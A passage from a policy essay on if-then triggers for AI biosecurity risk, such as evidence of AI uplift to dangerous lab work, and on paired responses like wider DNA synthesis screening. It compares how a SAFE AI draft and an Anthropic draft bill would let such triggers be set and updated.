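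| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers |

A model does not set off any of them by merely answering a dangerous question. Panjabi is looking for signs that AI is helping people turn information into physical work. Such signs are closer to what uplift measures than benchmark scores are.

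The weakness of the proposed actions is that they have to exist before the trigger can work. Without independent tests, officials may never learn that a beginner has solved an expert's problem, and without tracing they may not recognise an AI-generated sequence. A complete scheme would need a second set of actions to respond to the trigger, such as restricting a model's biological functions to vetted users. Like RAND's if-then scheme for biological tools, it would also need someone to measure the change and someone with the power to respond.

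The SAFE AI draft would let the regulator write such triggers into its safety standards and revise them as trials produced better evidence. Anthropic's draft bill would not let the Commerce Department set standards, so Congress would have to put the triggers in the statute and pass a new law to update them.
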